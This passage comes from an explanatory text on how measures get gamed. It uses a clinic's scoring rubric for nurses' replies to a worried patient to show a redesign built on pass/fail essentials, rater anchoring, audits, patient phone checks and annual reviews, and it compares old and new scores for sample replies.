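Manheim recommends scheduled reviews because even a well-designed measure tends to go wrong as people adapt to it. A measure may need replacing if the rewarded score keeps rising while the held-back score stays flat. A new measure may be harder to game for a time, but it will have unfamiliar faults, and its scores won't be directly comparable with those from earlier years. Scoring the same replies with both the old and new measures for a few months would make comparison easier.

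Sometimes an institution should keep a measure but stop attaching rewards to it. Managers could use scores to pair nurses who are doing well with those who need help. If even that distorts the work, or the measure costs more than it is worth, Manheim would stop measuring.

### A new rubric for the worried patient

The clinic's original rubric gave up to four points for medical accuracy and three each for advice on urgent care and for responding to the patient's fear. Before changing it, the managers could ask a nurse to write the worst reply that would still score ten. The nurse might explain the liver result correctly, paste in twelve alarming symptoms with directions to the emergency department, and open with a stock sentence of sympathy. The clinic could then make these changes:

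| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A reply fails unless it names the relevant warning symptoms and says where to go and how soon | Extras that make up for a missing essential |
| A reply fails if it calls cancer the likely cause or lists symptoms irrelevant to this result | Padding and harmful additions |
| "Responds to the patient's fear" becomes two yes-or-no criteria: the reply answers the worry the patient described, and it says what will happen before the appointment | Stock sympathy, and raters who read the criterion differently |
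| Raters score anchor replies before they start | Differences in severity |
| Nurses get fixed pay and see their scores as feedback | Effort moving away from whatever the rubric leaves out |
| The clinic publishes the criteria but not which replies it will score | Effort saved for the scored replies |
| A doctor with no stake in the scores re-marks a random 5% of scored replies, using the patients' records | False or careless scoring, and errors that a judge model cannot see in the text |
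| Somebody phones a sample of patients to ask what they would do if they felt worse, and no reward depends on the answers | Scores that rise while patients understand no more |
| The managers review the rubric every year against those phone calls | Tricks that nurses or chatbots have learned since the last review |

The first three changes alter the result for particular replies:

| Reply | Old score | New result |
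|---|---|---|
| Accurate and warm, with no advice on urgent care | 7 | Fails |
| Accurate, with twelve symptoms and stock sympathy | 10 | Fails |
| Slightly incomplete on the liver result, but gives the two relevant symptoms with directions and answers the patient's own worry | 9 | Passes |

The old rubric would have ranked the second reply first. The new one will also reject some good replies, e.g. when a rater wrongly thinks a symptom is irrelevant, so a doctor should look at each failed reply before anyone rewrites it. The managers can estimate how many good replies it will reject by trying it on last year's messages. They will also find that the new rules forbid calling cancer likely but don't cover mentioning it as a rare possibility. Nurses disagreed about that from the start, and the clinic still has to settle it with them and with patients.
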